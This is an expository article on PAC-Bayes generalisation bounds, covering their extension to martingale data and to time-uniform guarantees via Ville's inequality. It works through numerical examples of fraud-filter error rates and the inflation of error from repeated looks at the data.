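# Martingale and time-uniform PAC-Bayes bounds for data that arrive in sequence

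## What do a PAC-Bayes bound and a martingale say, and why does repeated checking matter?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a statistical guarantee on how often a predictor will err on new data, calculated from how often it erred on data already collected. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which in learning theory describes guarantees that hold with a stated probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, a prior and a posterior, whose names come from Bayesian statistics. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester began the subject in the late 1990s. Most of the bounds proved since then apply to a sample whose size the analyst fixes in advance. But data often arrive one item at a time, and people look at the results as they come in. The bounds for that setting are based on martingales, the mathematical model of a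 fair game.

### The error rate of a predictor chosen on the data

Suppose a company has 100 candidate filters for catching fraudulent messages, and 1,000 messages that its staff have labelled correctly. Write θ for a filter and Z for a message together with its label. The loss f(Z, θ) is 1 if filter θ gets the message wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The risk of the filter is its expected loss on a new message from the same source,

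R(θ) = E[f(Z, θ)],

which for this 0/1 loss is simply the failure rate. Nobody can observe it. The company can observe the empirical risk, the share of the n labelled messages that the filter got wrong:

R̂_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ f(Z_i, θ).

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean. If a filter was picked before anyone looked at the messages, the inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 3.9 percentage points.

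But the company will pick the filter with the best score, and the inequality does not cover that choice. Catoni (2007) explains in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that the expected empirical risk of a fixed predictor equals its true risk, but that this no longer holds once the predictor depends on the sample. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the situation to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers take part, one of them is likely to hit the bull's-eye by luck. If all 100 filters had a true error rate of 30% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would typically have an observed error rate of about 26%. Adding 3.9 points to the best filter's score would then give a figure below the true 30% about three times in ten.

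The simplest repair is a union bound, which divides δ equally among the 100 filters so that the inequality holds for all of them together. The margin becomes √(log(100/δ)/(2n)). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works out this case for a best observed error of 26%, and obtains a margin of 6.2 points and a guaranteed failure rate below 32.2%. Choosing among M predictors thus adds log M to the numerator under the square root. This term is small for a short list, but it makes the bound useless for an infinite set, such as all settings of a model with continuous parameters, because the margin becomes infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same approach to any set of predictors.

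### Prior, posterior and Catoni's bound

For the extension, the company chooses a probability distribution ρ over filters, called the posterior, instead of a single filter. For each incoming message, it draws a filter at random from ρ. The failure rate of this randomised classifier is the average risk E_ρ[R(θ)]. Before seeing the labelled messages, the company also chooses a prior ν, another distribution over the same filters, which may reflect a guess about which ones are good. Despite the Bayesian names, the company can choose any ρ and need not derive it from ν by Bayes' rule.

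The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite list of filters it is

KL(ρ‖ν) = Σ ρ(θ) log(ρ(θ)/ν(θ)),

with the natural logarithm, and an integral takes the place of the sum for continuous parameters. It is zero when ρ and ν coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if ρ puts weight where ν has none. If the company puts all its weight on a single filter θ, the divergence is log(1/ν(θ)). Under a prior that treats 100 filters equally this is log 100, which is the price in the union bound.

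Catoni published the following bound in 2003. It applies to independent data from one source and losses between 0 and 1. Fix a prior ν, a failure probability δ, a sample size n and a tuning parameter λ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/λ.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) stress in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* that the order of these clauses matters. The analyst fixes ν, δ, n and λ before the data arrive. The inequality then holds for all ρ at once, including one chosen after studying the data.

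An example with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, λ = 200 and the equal-weights prior illustrates how the terms trade off. In this example, the average error rate on the labelled messages is 40% across all the filters and 27% across the ten best, and the best filter's error rate is 26%.

| Posterior | Observed error | KL(ρ‖ν) | Margin | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 filters equally | 40% | 0 | 4.0 points | 44.0% |
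| Ten best equally | 27% | 2.30 | 5.1 points | 32.1% |
| Single best | 26% | 4.61 | 6.3 points | 32.3% |

Spreading the weight over ten filters raises the observed error by a point here and lowers the margin by slightly more than that. The posterior that minimizes the right-hand side, called the Gibbs posterior, gives each filter a weight proportional to ν(θ) exp(−λR̂_n(θ)), so the weight falls exponentially as the observed error rises.

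Increasing λ raises the term λ/(8n) and shrinks the last one. The best value is √(8n(KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))), which depends on ρ and therefore on the data, so the analyst can't simply substitute it into the bound. Alquier describes the usual solution, which is to list a finite number of candidate values before seeing the data, use whichever gives the smallest bound, and account for the choice by adding the logarithm of the number of candidates to log(1/δ).

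A PAC-Bayes bound can be true but too loose to be useful. Alquier considers a small neural network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1, that classifies all of its 10,000 training images correctly. If every setting of the weights has equal prior probability, the upper bound on the network's failure rate is well above 100%. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds below 100% for practical networks, and much of the later work on PAC-Bayes has been on priors and bounds that give tighter guarantees.

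### A proof in a few lines

The argument starts with one fixed filter θ. Hoeffding's lemma concerns a random quantity U with mean zero whose values lie in an interval of length 1, and it gives E[exp(sU)] ≤ exp(s²/8) for every number s. Each gap R(θ) − f(Z_i, θ) is such a quantity, and the n gaps are independent. Setting s = λ/n and multiplying the n factors together yields

E[exp(λ(R(θ) − R̂_n(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

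Divide both sides by the right-hand side and average over filters drawn from the prior. This defines a single random number,

M = E_ν[exp(λ(R(θ) − R̂_n(θ)) − λ²/(8n))],

which depends on the sample but not on any posterior. Its expectation over samples is at most 1, because the average over samples and the average over filters can trade places (Fubini's theorem). Markov's inequality then finishes the probabilistic part: a nonnegative random number with expectation at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So M < 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

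The posterior enters through the change-of-measure formula, which Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in general form in 1975. For any bounded function h of the filter,

log E_ν[exp(h(θ))] = sup over ρ of {E_ρ[h(θ)] − KL(ρ‖ν)}.

To see why, let ν_h be the prior reweighted in proportion to exp(h(θ)). Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

KL(ρ‖ν_h) = KL(ρ‖ν) − E_ρ[h(θ)] + log E_ν[exp(h(θ))].

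The left-hand side is never negative and equals zero when ρ = ν_h, which is exactly the claim.

Now take h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − R̂_n(θ)) − λ²/(8n), so that the left-hand side of the formula is log M. Whenever M < 1/δ, every posterior satisfies

λE_ρ[R(θ) − R̂_n(θ)] − λ²/(8n) − KL(ρ‖ν) < log(1/δ),

and moving terms across and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound.

The proof also shows why the posterior ρ may depend on the data while the prior ν may not. The only random condition in the proof is M < 1/δ, which does not involve ρ. When it is met, the inequality holds for every distribution over filters, so the company can choose ρ after seeing the data. But M does depend on ν. If ν were chosen after seeing the sample, the proof could no longer swap the order of the two averages, and the expectation of M might exceed 1. For example, the company could find the best-scoring filter and put all the prior's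 weight on it. The divergence would then be zero and, for a suitable λ, the margin would shrink to the 3.9 points that failed about three times in ten for the winning filter above. If a prior fixed in advance turns out to be a bad guess, the bound is loose but still valid.

M also depends on the sample size. The M for 1,100 messages differs from the M for 1,000 and has its own chance of being too large. The proof covers only the M for the sample size that the analyst chose beforehand.

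### Fair games

A betting game illustrates some terms used for sequential data. A gambler bets on tosses of a fair coin, winning the stake on heads and losing it on tails. The growing record of results is the filtration, and F_t denotes what the gambler knows after t tosses. The gambler may use the record so far to choose the next stake, for example by doubling it after a loss, but cannot see the coming toss. Probabilists call such a stake predictable.

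Under any betting system, the gain on the next toss has mean zero given the past. A sequence of quantities with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and its running total S_t is a martingale, which means E[S_{t+1} | F_t] = S_t. The gains need not be independent, since early results can affect later stakes. If the casino charges a fee for each toss, the gambler's total is expected to fall on the next toss, and it is a supermartingale. It is a nonnegative supermartingale if the gambler starts with some money and may never go into debt.

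If a filter is fixed in advance and the messages are independent, the gaps R(θ) − f(Z_i, θ) have mean zero given the past, so their running total is a martingale. Messages in a real stream may depend on earlier ones, for instance when fraudsters adapt to what got through. The gaps are still martingale differences if we replace R(θ) with the conditional risk E[f(Z_i, θ) | F_{i−1}], the expected loss at step i given everything before it. Chugg and colleagues define risk as the running average of these conditional expectations, and many of their bounds don't require independent data.

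A stopping time is a rule for quitting that uses only the record so far. "Quit on first being ten pounds ahead" is a stopping time, but "quit just before the next loss" is not, because it depends on the coming toss. The gambler's expected profit is zero after any number of tosses fixed in advance. Yet with one-pound stakes, unlimited credit and unlimited time, the running total reaches plus ten sooner or later with probability 1, so a gambler who quits at that moment profits from a fair game. A company that recalculates a bound after every batch of labelled messages, and stops as soon as the figure falls below its target, can likewise reach its target by chance. Without credit, the gambler's money cannot fall below zero, and a profit is no longer certain. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a process, a nonnegative supermartingale, ever grows by a given factor.

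### What repeated checking does to a guarantee

Medical statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to learning algorithms. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would produce a "significant" difference if the investigators ran a standard 5% test several times as the data accumulated. For five tests the probability was 0.14169, a figure that SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a software manual, quotes from their paper. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a longer run of values, for normally distributed responses and tests at equal intervals:

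| Number of 5% tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Five independent tests would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and ten would give 40%. The true figures are lower because successive tests share most of their data, so a test that finds nothing significant is likely to be followed by another that finds nothing. This overlap slows the growth in false positives but does not stop it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the standardised difference eventually passes any fixed threshold, so an investigator who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to report an effect that does not exist.

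The inflation is milder at first when each observation is a success or a failure, as with the 0/1 loss. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces values from the 1969 paper for a test after every observation. After ten observations the chance of a false positive is 5.5% for binary data and 19.4% for normal data, and after 100 it is 22.7% and 37.4%. The difference arises partly because a handful of binary results cannot reach significance at all, which matters less as the sample grows. For example, five heads in a row from a fair coin have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

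People do check repeatedly. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed their results while still running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same habit in online experiments, where companies watch results continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample size.

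If the number of looks is known beforehand, a stricter threshold at each look restores the overall error rate. Pocock calculates that keeping the overall error rate at 5% requires a threshold of 1.58% at each of five looks, or 1.06% at each of ten. This method does not work for open-ended monitoring, because the required threshold falls towards zero as the planned number of looks rises.

Catoni's bound can fail in the same way, though it is looser than it needs to be for most actual losses because Hoeffding's lemma covers the worst case among all losses between 0 and 1. For a single filter with a true failure rate of 30%, the margin of 3.9 points on 1,000 messages is about 2.7 standard deviations, so the bound fails roughly 0.4% of the time at one look instead of the permitted 5%. A few extra looks would do little harm in that case. But if the company retunes λ to each new sample size, the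 margin and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays at 2.7 standard deviations however many messages arrive. Given enough looks, the filter's observed error will fall more than 2.7 standard deviations below its true failure rate, and the bound will then be false.

The company has Catoni's bound, which is a fixed-time bound. This means that for each n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds at n. Open-ended monitoring requires a time-uniform bound, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for all n simultaneously. Similarly, a 5% chance of rain on each day of the year is a much weaker forecast than a 5% chance of any rain during the whole year, because the daily forecast is compatible with near certainty that it will rain on some day.

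A crude way to extend a bound from one fixed sample size to all sample sizes at once is to give the nth look a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ over all n, so by a union bound the inequality holds at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The log(1/δ) term in the margin then grows by about 2 log n, and Chugg and colleagues dismiss naive union bounds over all of time as too loose.

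A confidence sequence is the time-uniform version of a confidence interval. It is a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain their targets. Howard and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, at every stopping time, the interval contains its target with probability at least 1 − δ, which is why "anytime-valid" and "time-uniform" are interchangeable names for such guarantees. If the intervals are right at all times, they are right whenever the analyst stops. To prove the converse, consider the rule "stop at the first interval that misses its target". When the target is a fixed number, this rule is formally a stopping time because whether an interval has missed depends only on the data so far, even though an analyst who doesn't know the target couldn't follow the rule. A guarantee that holds at every stopping time must hold at this one, so the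 probability that any interval ever misses is at most δ.

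## How was PAC-Bayes extended from independent data to martingales?

Dependence is another obstacle to using Catoni's bound on a stream of data, besides repeated looks. The proof in the previous section assumed independent messages, but a company's messages may be dependent if fraudsters adapt to its filter. The same problem arises in any system with memory. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, the loss at each step depends on the past through the system's state, so the classical bounds do not apply directly.

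*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) describes two earlier attempts to deal with dependence, both from 2010. Ralaivola and colleagues split the sample into subsets whose members were independent or nearly so. This reduces the effective sample size, and it does not work when each item depends on the whole history. Lever and colleagues applied PAC-Bayes to the particular martingales that arise from U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of data points. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011), published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2012, gave the general theory and proved PAC-Bayes versions of three inequalities for martingales.

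### One martingale for each predictor

Write μ_i(θ) = E[f(Z_i, θ) | F_{i−1}] for the conditional risk of predictor θ at step i, and let

D_i(θ) = μ_i(θ) − f(Z_i, θ), M_n(θ) = D_1(θ) + … + D_n(θ).

The running total M_n(θ) of these gaps is a martingale, as the previous section explained. Dividing it by n gives the average conditional risk minus the observed error. For a randomised predictor, the corresponding total is the average M_n(ρ) = E_ρ[M_n(θ)]. Adding an upper bound on M_n(ρ)/n to the predictor's observed error gives an upper bound on its average conditional risk.

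A company with 100 filters has 100 such martingales, all computed from the same messages. Two similar filters tend to make the same mistakes, so their martingales move together. If the filters have continuous parameters, there are uncountably many martingales, too many for a union bound.

The change-of-measure formula deals with both problems. It applies to functions of θ and holds for every possible sample, so the martingales can depend on one another in any way. The proof needs only a bound on the expected exponential for each fixed θ, and the remaining steps are the same as for Catoni's bound. The change of measure leaves some slack. According to *Information on trajectories* (2026), the usual bound discards exactly the KL divergence between ρ and a reweighted version of the prior, and so does the martingale version.

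We therefore need good exponential inequalities for a single martingale. The proof in the previous section used independence only to multiply n expectations together. Each inequality below replaces that step with one that conditions on the past.

### Replacing dependent losses with coin tosses

The paper's comparison lemma concerns quantities X_1, …, X_n between 0 and 1, each with a known conditional mean: E[X_i | X_1, …, X_{i−1}] = b_i, where the b_i are fixed numbers. Let Y_1, …, Y_n be independent coin tosses, with Y_i equal to 1 with probability b_i and 0 otherwise. Then for every convex function φ,

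E[φ(X_1, …, X_n)] ≤ E[φ(Y_1, …, Y_n)].

For n = 1, this holds because a convex function lies below its chord: φ(x) ≤ (1 − x)φ(0) + xφ(1). Taking expectations replaces x by b_1, and the right-hand side becomes the expectation of φ for a coin toss. For larger n, the value of φ at a point of the cube [0,1]^n is at most a weighted average of its values at the corners. Each corner's weight is a product of n factors, each either x_i or 1 − x_i. Given the first n − 1 values, the last factor has expectation b_n or 1 − b_n, which is constant and so comes out of the expectation. The same step then takes out the other factors one at a time, from last to first.

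Andreas Maurer had proved the lemma for independent variables in 2004. The new proof requires only that the conditional means be fixed. They can differ from step to step but cannot depend on earlier outcomes, because then b_n could not be taken out of the expectation.

Seldin and colleagues apply the lemma to the binary KL divergence,

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how far a coin with success probability p is from one with success probability q. Suppose that all the conditional means equal b, and let φ be exp(n kl(X̄‖b)), where X̄ is the average of the X_i. This function is convex, so it is enough to bound its expectation for independent tosses. The probability of k successes in n tosses, multiplied by exp(n kl(k/n‖b)), simplifies to

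C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^{n−k},

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. The unknown b has cancelled. What is left is the probability of k successes with a coin whose success probability is k/n, which is at most 1. Since k takes n + 1 values, the expectation is at most n + 1. A more careful calculation lowers this to 2√n when n is at least 8.

Change of measure and Markov's inequality then give the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

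kl(E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + log((n + 1)/δ))/n.

This has the same form as the classical theorem for independent data. To get a bound on the risk, the analyst solves numerically for the largest risk that satisfies the inequality. For example, suppose the randomised filter has an observed error of 1% on n = 10,000 messages, with KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.00172, and the failure rate is at most 1.70%. Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| ≤ √(kl(p‖q)/2), avoids the numerical step but gives a weaker bound of 3.9%, because it is loose when the error is close to 0 or 1.

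Each predictor must have the same conditional risk R(θ) at every step, whatever has happened before, but its losses can depend on the past in other ways, for example through their variance. Bandit algorithms can meet this condition even though they choose their own data, because they can reweight the results to keep the mean constant. The condition fails for a filter whose failure rate rises as fraudsters learn to evade it.

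### The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality

For conditional risks that change, the simplest tool is the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality. Suppose that D_i(θ) always lies between α_i and β_i. Given the past, it has mean zero, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to it:

E[exp(λD_i(θ)) | F_{i−1}] ≤ exp(λ²(β_i − α_i)²/8).

To bound E[exp(λM_n(θ))], first average over the last step with the past held fixed. This replaces the last factor by a constant. Repeating the step back to the beginning gives exp((λ²/8) Σ(β_i − α_i)²), just as if the gaps were independent. The PAC-Bayes version says that for a fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

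|M_n(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ))/λ + (λ/8) Σ(β_i − α_i)².

The 2 in log(2/δ) comes from bounding deviations in both directions. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap D_i(θ) lies in an interval of length 1 once the past is known. The position of the interval may depend on the past, because the lemma applies at each step separately. Dividing by n and renaming nλ as λ then gives Catoni's bound, apart from the 2. Catoni's bound therefore holds without independent data, provided that the risk on the left-hand side is the average conditional risk.

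### The Bernstein inequality

Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of the losses. A filter that fails on 1% of messages has a loss of 0 almost all the time, and its observed error fluctuates much less than the range suggests. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account through the conditional variance

V_n(θ) = Σ E[D_i(θ)² | F_{i−1}].

Suppose that |D_i(θ)| ≤ K for every i and θ, and that 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/K. The derivation starts from the elementary inequality

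e^x ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x² for all x ≤ 1,

in which both sides are equal at x = 0 and x = 1. Set x = λD_i(θ), which is at most 1 because of the limit on λ. Taking expectations given the past removes the linear term, since D_i(θ) has conditional mean zero, and leaves

E[exp(λD_i(θ)) | F_{i−1}] ≤ 1 + (e − 2)λ² E[D_i(θ)² | F_{i−1}] ≤ exp((e − 2)λ² E[D_i(θ)² | F_{i−1}]).

The last inequality is 1 + y ≤ e^y. The exponent on the right is predictable, so we can divide by the right-hand side inside the conditional expectation:

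E[exp(λD_i(θ) − (e − 2)λ² E[D_i(θ)² | F_{i−1}]) | F_{i−1}] ≤ 1.

Multiplying these factors together and averaging from the last step back to the first gives

E[exp(λM_n(θ) − (e − 2)λ²V_n(θ))] ≤ 1.

Now take h(θ) to be the exponent in this expression and repeat the argument of the previous section. The average of exp(h(θ)) over the prior has expectation at most 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it is below 2/δ. When it is, every posterior satisfies

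λM_n(ρ) − (e − 2)λ²V_n(ρ) ≤ KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ),

where V_n(ρ) is the average of V_n(θ) under ρ. The same argument for −M_n takes the other δ/2. Dividing by λ gives

|M_n(ρ)| ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ))/λ + (e − 2)λV_n(ρ).

### Why one value of λ is not enough

In the last inequality, one term falls as λ grows and the other rises. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

λ* = √((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ))/((e − 2)V_n(ρ))).

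As with Catoni's bound, the best λ, written λ*, depends on the posterior, and here also on the variance. For example, with V_n(ρ) = 100 and δ = 0.05, λ* is 0.23 for a posterior equal to the prior and 0.86 for one with a divergence of 50 from the prior. If an analyst fixed λ at 0.23 and ended up with the second posterior, the bound on |M_n(ρ)| would be 253, about twice the 124 from using λ*.

The remedy is again a list of values fixed in advance, which Seldin and colleagues choose as follows. The divergence cannot be negative and V_n(ρ) cannot exceed K²n, so λ* is never below (1/K)√(log(2/δ)/((e − 2)n)). Values above 1/K are not allowed. Between these limits the list forms a geometric grid, in which each value is c times the one before, for some c > 1 such as 1.1. Adding 1/K itself at the end makes

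m = ⌈log(√((e − 2)n/log(2/δ)))/log c⌉ + 1

values in total, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. Each value gets a failure probability of δ/m, so log(2/δ) becomes log(2m/δ).

Write U = KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2m/δ). If the ideal λ lies within the allowed range, some grid value exceeds it by a factor of at most c. Moving up to that value lowers the first term and multiplies the second by at most c. Each term was √((e − 2)V_n(ρ)U) at the ideal value, and so

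|M_n(ρ)| ≤ (1 + c)√((e − 2)V_n(ρ)U) whenever √(U/((e − 2)V_n(ρ))) ≤ 1/K.

This side condition says that the ideal λ is no larger than 1/K, the point beyond which the elementary inequality for e^x might fail. When the variance is so small that the condition is not met, the best the analyst can do is to take λ = 1/K. The first term is then KU. The second is less than KU, because the failed condition means that (e − 2)V_n(ρ) < K²U. This gives the theorem's other case:

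|M_n(ρ)| ≤ 2KU.

Here the variance has dropped out, and the margin per message is 2KU/n, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality needs a grid as well, because its best λ depends on the divergence. It has no upper limit on λ, so the grid is infinite, and the value numbered i (starting from 0) receives a failure probability of δ/2^{i+1}. The result is

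|M_n(ρ)| ≤ ((1 + c)/(2√2)) √((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2/δ) + ε(ρ)) Σ(β_i − α_i)²),

with ε(ρ) = (log 2/(2 log c))(1 + log(KL(ρ‖ν)/log(2/δ))). This published correction cannot be right for posteriors close to the prior, since it tends to minus infinity as the divergence goes to zero. The grid index in the paper's own proof has an extra 1 inside the logarithm, which prevents this. It is safer to put a grid value and its share of δ directly into the inequality for fixed λ.

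### The two bounds in numbers

Consider 10,000 messages, with losses between 0 and 1 and a conditional variance of 0.01 at each step, roughly that of a filter with a 1% failure rate. Let KL(ρ‖ν) = 5, δ = 0.05 and c = 1.1. Then K = 1 and V_n(ρ) = 100.

For the Bernstein bound, the grid has m = 41 values, so U = 5 + log(1,640) = 12.4. The ideal λ is √(12.4/71.8) = 0.42, which satisfies the side condition. The bound on |M_n(ρ)| is 2.1 × √(71.8 × 12.4) = 62.7, or 0.0063 per message.

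For the Hoeffding–Azuma bound, the squared ranges add up to 10,000 and ε(ρ) = 4.74. The bound is 0.742 × √(13.43 × 10,000) = 272, or 0.027 per message. Plugging in the grid value chosen in the proof gives 252, or 0.025 per message. The company would add about 2.7 percentage points to the observed error under Hoeffding–Azuma and 0.63 under Bernstein.

Most of this difference comes from the variance. If the analyst had guessed the best λ in advance for each inequality, the margins would be 2.1 and 0.50 points. With the best λ for each, the Bernstein margin is smaller whenever the variance per step is below 1/(8(e − 2)) = 0.174. For a 0/1 loss, that means a failure rate below about 22% or above about 78%. Near 50%, the Bernstein margin is slightly larger.

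If the variance per step were below 0.0017, the side condition would fail and the other case would apply. The Bernstein margin would then be 2 × 12.4/10,000, or 0.25 points.

The grid adds little to the bound for large samples because m grows only with the logarithm of n, and the bound contains the logarithm of m. Going from 10,000 messages to a million raises m from 41 to 65 and adds less than 0.5 to U. But at 10,000 messages the grid raises the Bernstein bound by a quarter, from 50.0 to 62.7. Part of that increase comes from the factor 1 + c, which covers the worst case. Trying all 41 values and keeping the smallest result gives 59.8. Doing the same with a coarser grid of only seven values (c = 2) gives 55.4.

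A rough guess at λ may do as well. If the guess is within a factor of two of the best value, the sum of the two terms increases by at most 25%, since at worst one term doubles and the other halves. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, tested this on simulated data with a Bernstein bound. They found that a fixed λ, chosen without the data, gave better bounds than either the grid or tuning λ on half of the sample. Whenever the sample was large enough for the bound to be informative, the bound changed little near the best λ, so a reasonable guess was almost as good.

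### What to do about the unknown variance

The figure of 0.63 points assumes that the company knows V_n(ρ), which it usually doesn't. V_n(ρ) is a sum of conditional variances, which depend on how likely each message was given the past, and the company sees only the messages that arrived. The sample variance of the losses is a different quantity, and substituting it for V_n(ρ) without further argument would invalidate the guarantee.

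The analyst can replace V_n(ρ) with an upper bound, which may depend on the data. Because the inequality holds for all m values of λ in the grid at once, the analyst can calculate this upper bound from the sample and then pick the grid value that suits it. With a single λ fixed in advance, the result would still be valid, but the analyst could not adapt λ to the upper bound. In bandit problems, such an upper bound can be calculated from the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its actions.

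For losses between 0 and 1, there is also a general method. The conditional variance of such a loss is at most μ_i(θ)(1 − μ_i(θ)), which is at most μ_i(θ). Hence V_n(ρ) ≤ nr, where r is the average conditional risk under ρ, the very quantity that the company wants to bound. Substituting this into the Bernstein inequality gives

r ≤ E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)] + (1 + c)√((e − 2)rU/n),

which is a quadratic inequality in √r. With an observed error of 1% and the numbers above, its solution is r ≤ 1.85%, so not knowing the variance raises the margin from 0.63 to 0.85 points.

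| Inequality | What it needs besides losses in [0,1] | Margin at 1% observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding–Azuma | nothing | 2.7 points |
| Bernstein | conditional variance of 0.01 per step | 0.63 points |
| Bernstein with V_n(ρ) ≤ nr | nothing | 0.85 points |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | constant conditional risk | 0.70 points |

The kl margin falls to 0.60 points if 2√n replaces n + 1. When the conditional risk is constant and the error is close to zero, the kl inequality is therefore about as tight as Bernstein's with a known variance, and it requires neither estimating a variance nor choosing λ. Seldin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms, finding that Bernstein's inequality is clearly tighter only when there is a tight bound on the variance. The kl inequality cannot be used for a stream whose conditional risk may change, so the best margin in the table that the company can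 claim there is Bernstein's 0.85 points.

### All of these bounds are for one sample size

The theorems above allow dependence between messages, but they do not account for repeated looks at the data. Like Catoni's bound, each applies to an n that the analyst fixes in advance. The Bernstein grid also uses n to set its smallest λ and its length.

A companion paper, *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2011), does cover every sample size. It fixes a value of λ in advance for each time t and takes a union bound over all t, which adds 2 log(t + 1) to the sum of the divergence and log(2/δ). At t = 10,000 the added term is 18.4, while the other two total 8.7 in the example, so the margin with the best λ rises from 0.50 to 0.88 points.

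The derivation of the Bernstein inequality provides a way to avoid this penalty. To prove that the expected value of exp(λM_n(θ) − (e − 2)λ²V_n(θ)) is at most 1 at a given n, it shows that each new message multiplies this exponential by a factor whose conditional mean is at most 1. For a fixed λ, the exponential is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale in n, so Ville's inequality applies.

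## How does Ville's inequality make a PAC-Bayes bound hold at every time?

The fixed-time proofs end with Markov's inequality, which limits the chance that a nonnegative random variable is large at one chosen sample size. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale is ever large. For a fixed λ, replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's makes Catoni's bound and the martingale bounds of Hoeffding–Azuma and Bernstein type hold at every sample size, without changing their formulas.

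### Ville's inequality

Let N_0, N_1, N_2, … be a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. For every δ between 0 and 1,

P(N_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

In betting terms, a gambler who starts with one pound, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 pounds. Jean Ville published the result in 1939. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, note that people often credit it to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged that Ville had it first.

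For the proof, suppose the gambler leaves the table on first holding 1/δ pounds or more. Call that moment τ, with τ = ∞ if it never comes. The gambler's money at time t is then N_{min(t,τ)}, which stays constant after τ. Since τ is a stopping time, the gambler knows before each round whether to play it. The money doesn't change in a round that the gambler sits out, and in any other round its expected value does not rise. The stopped process is therefore still a nonnegative supermartingale, and its mean at any time n is at most 1. If τ ≤ n, the gambler holds at least 1/δ at time n, and otherwise at least 0. Hence

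1 ≥ E[N_{min(n,τ)}] ≥ (1/δ) P(τ ≤ n),

so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ for every n. As n grows, the events τ ≤ n grow towards the event that the process ever reaches 1/δ, which therefore has probability at most δ as well.

The proof uses the ban on debt when it replaces the money by 0 for τ > n.

Markov's inequality at a single time has the same right-hand side, δ. More looks do raise the true chance of seeing a value of 1/δ, but never above δ. How close it comes depends on what happens to the gambler's starting pound. The casino may take some of it in unfavourable games, gamblers who never reach the target may keep some, and the last bet may carry some beyond the target. *Information on trajectories* quotes an identity of de la Peña and Klass that accounts for all three. For a target b,

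P(N_t ≥ b for some t) = (1 − C − Q)/(b + J),

where C is the expected loss to unfavourable games before the target, Q is the expected money left on paths that never reach it, and J is the average overshoot on paths that do. For example, a gambler who stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin goes from 16 pounds to 32 or to nothing. The overshoot above 20 is 12, and the chance of getting there is 1/32, or 3.1%. A more careful gambler, who never stakes more than it takes to reach 20 exactly, gets there with probability 1/20, and Ville's inequality is then an equality.

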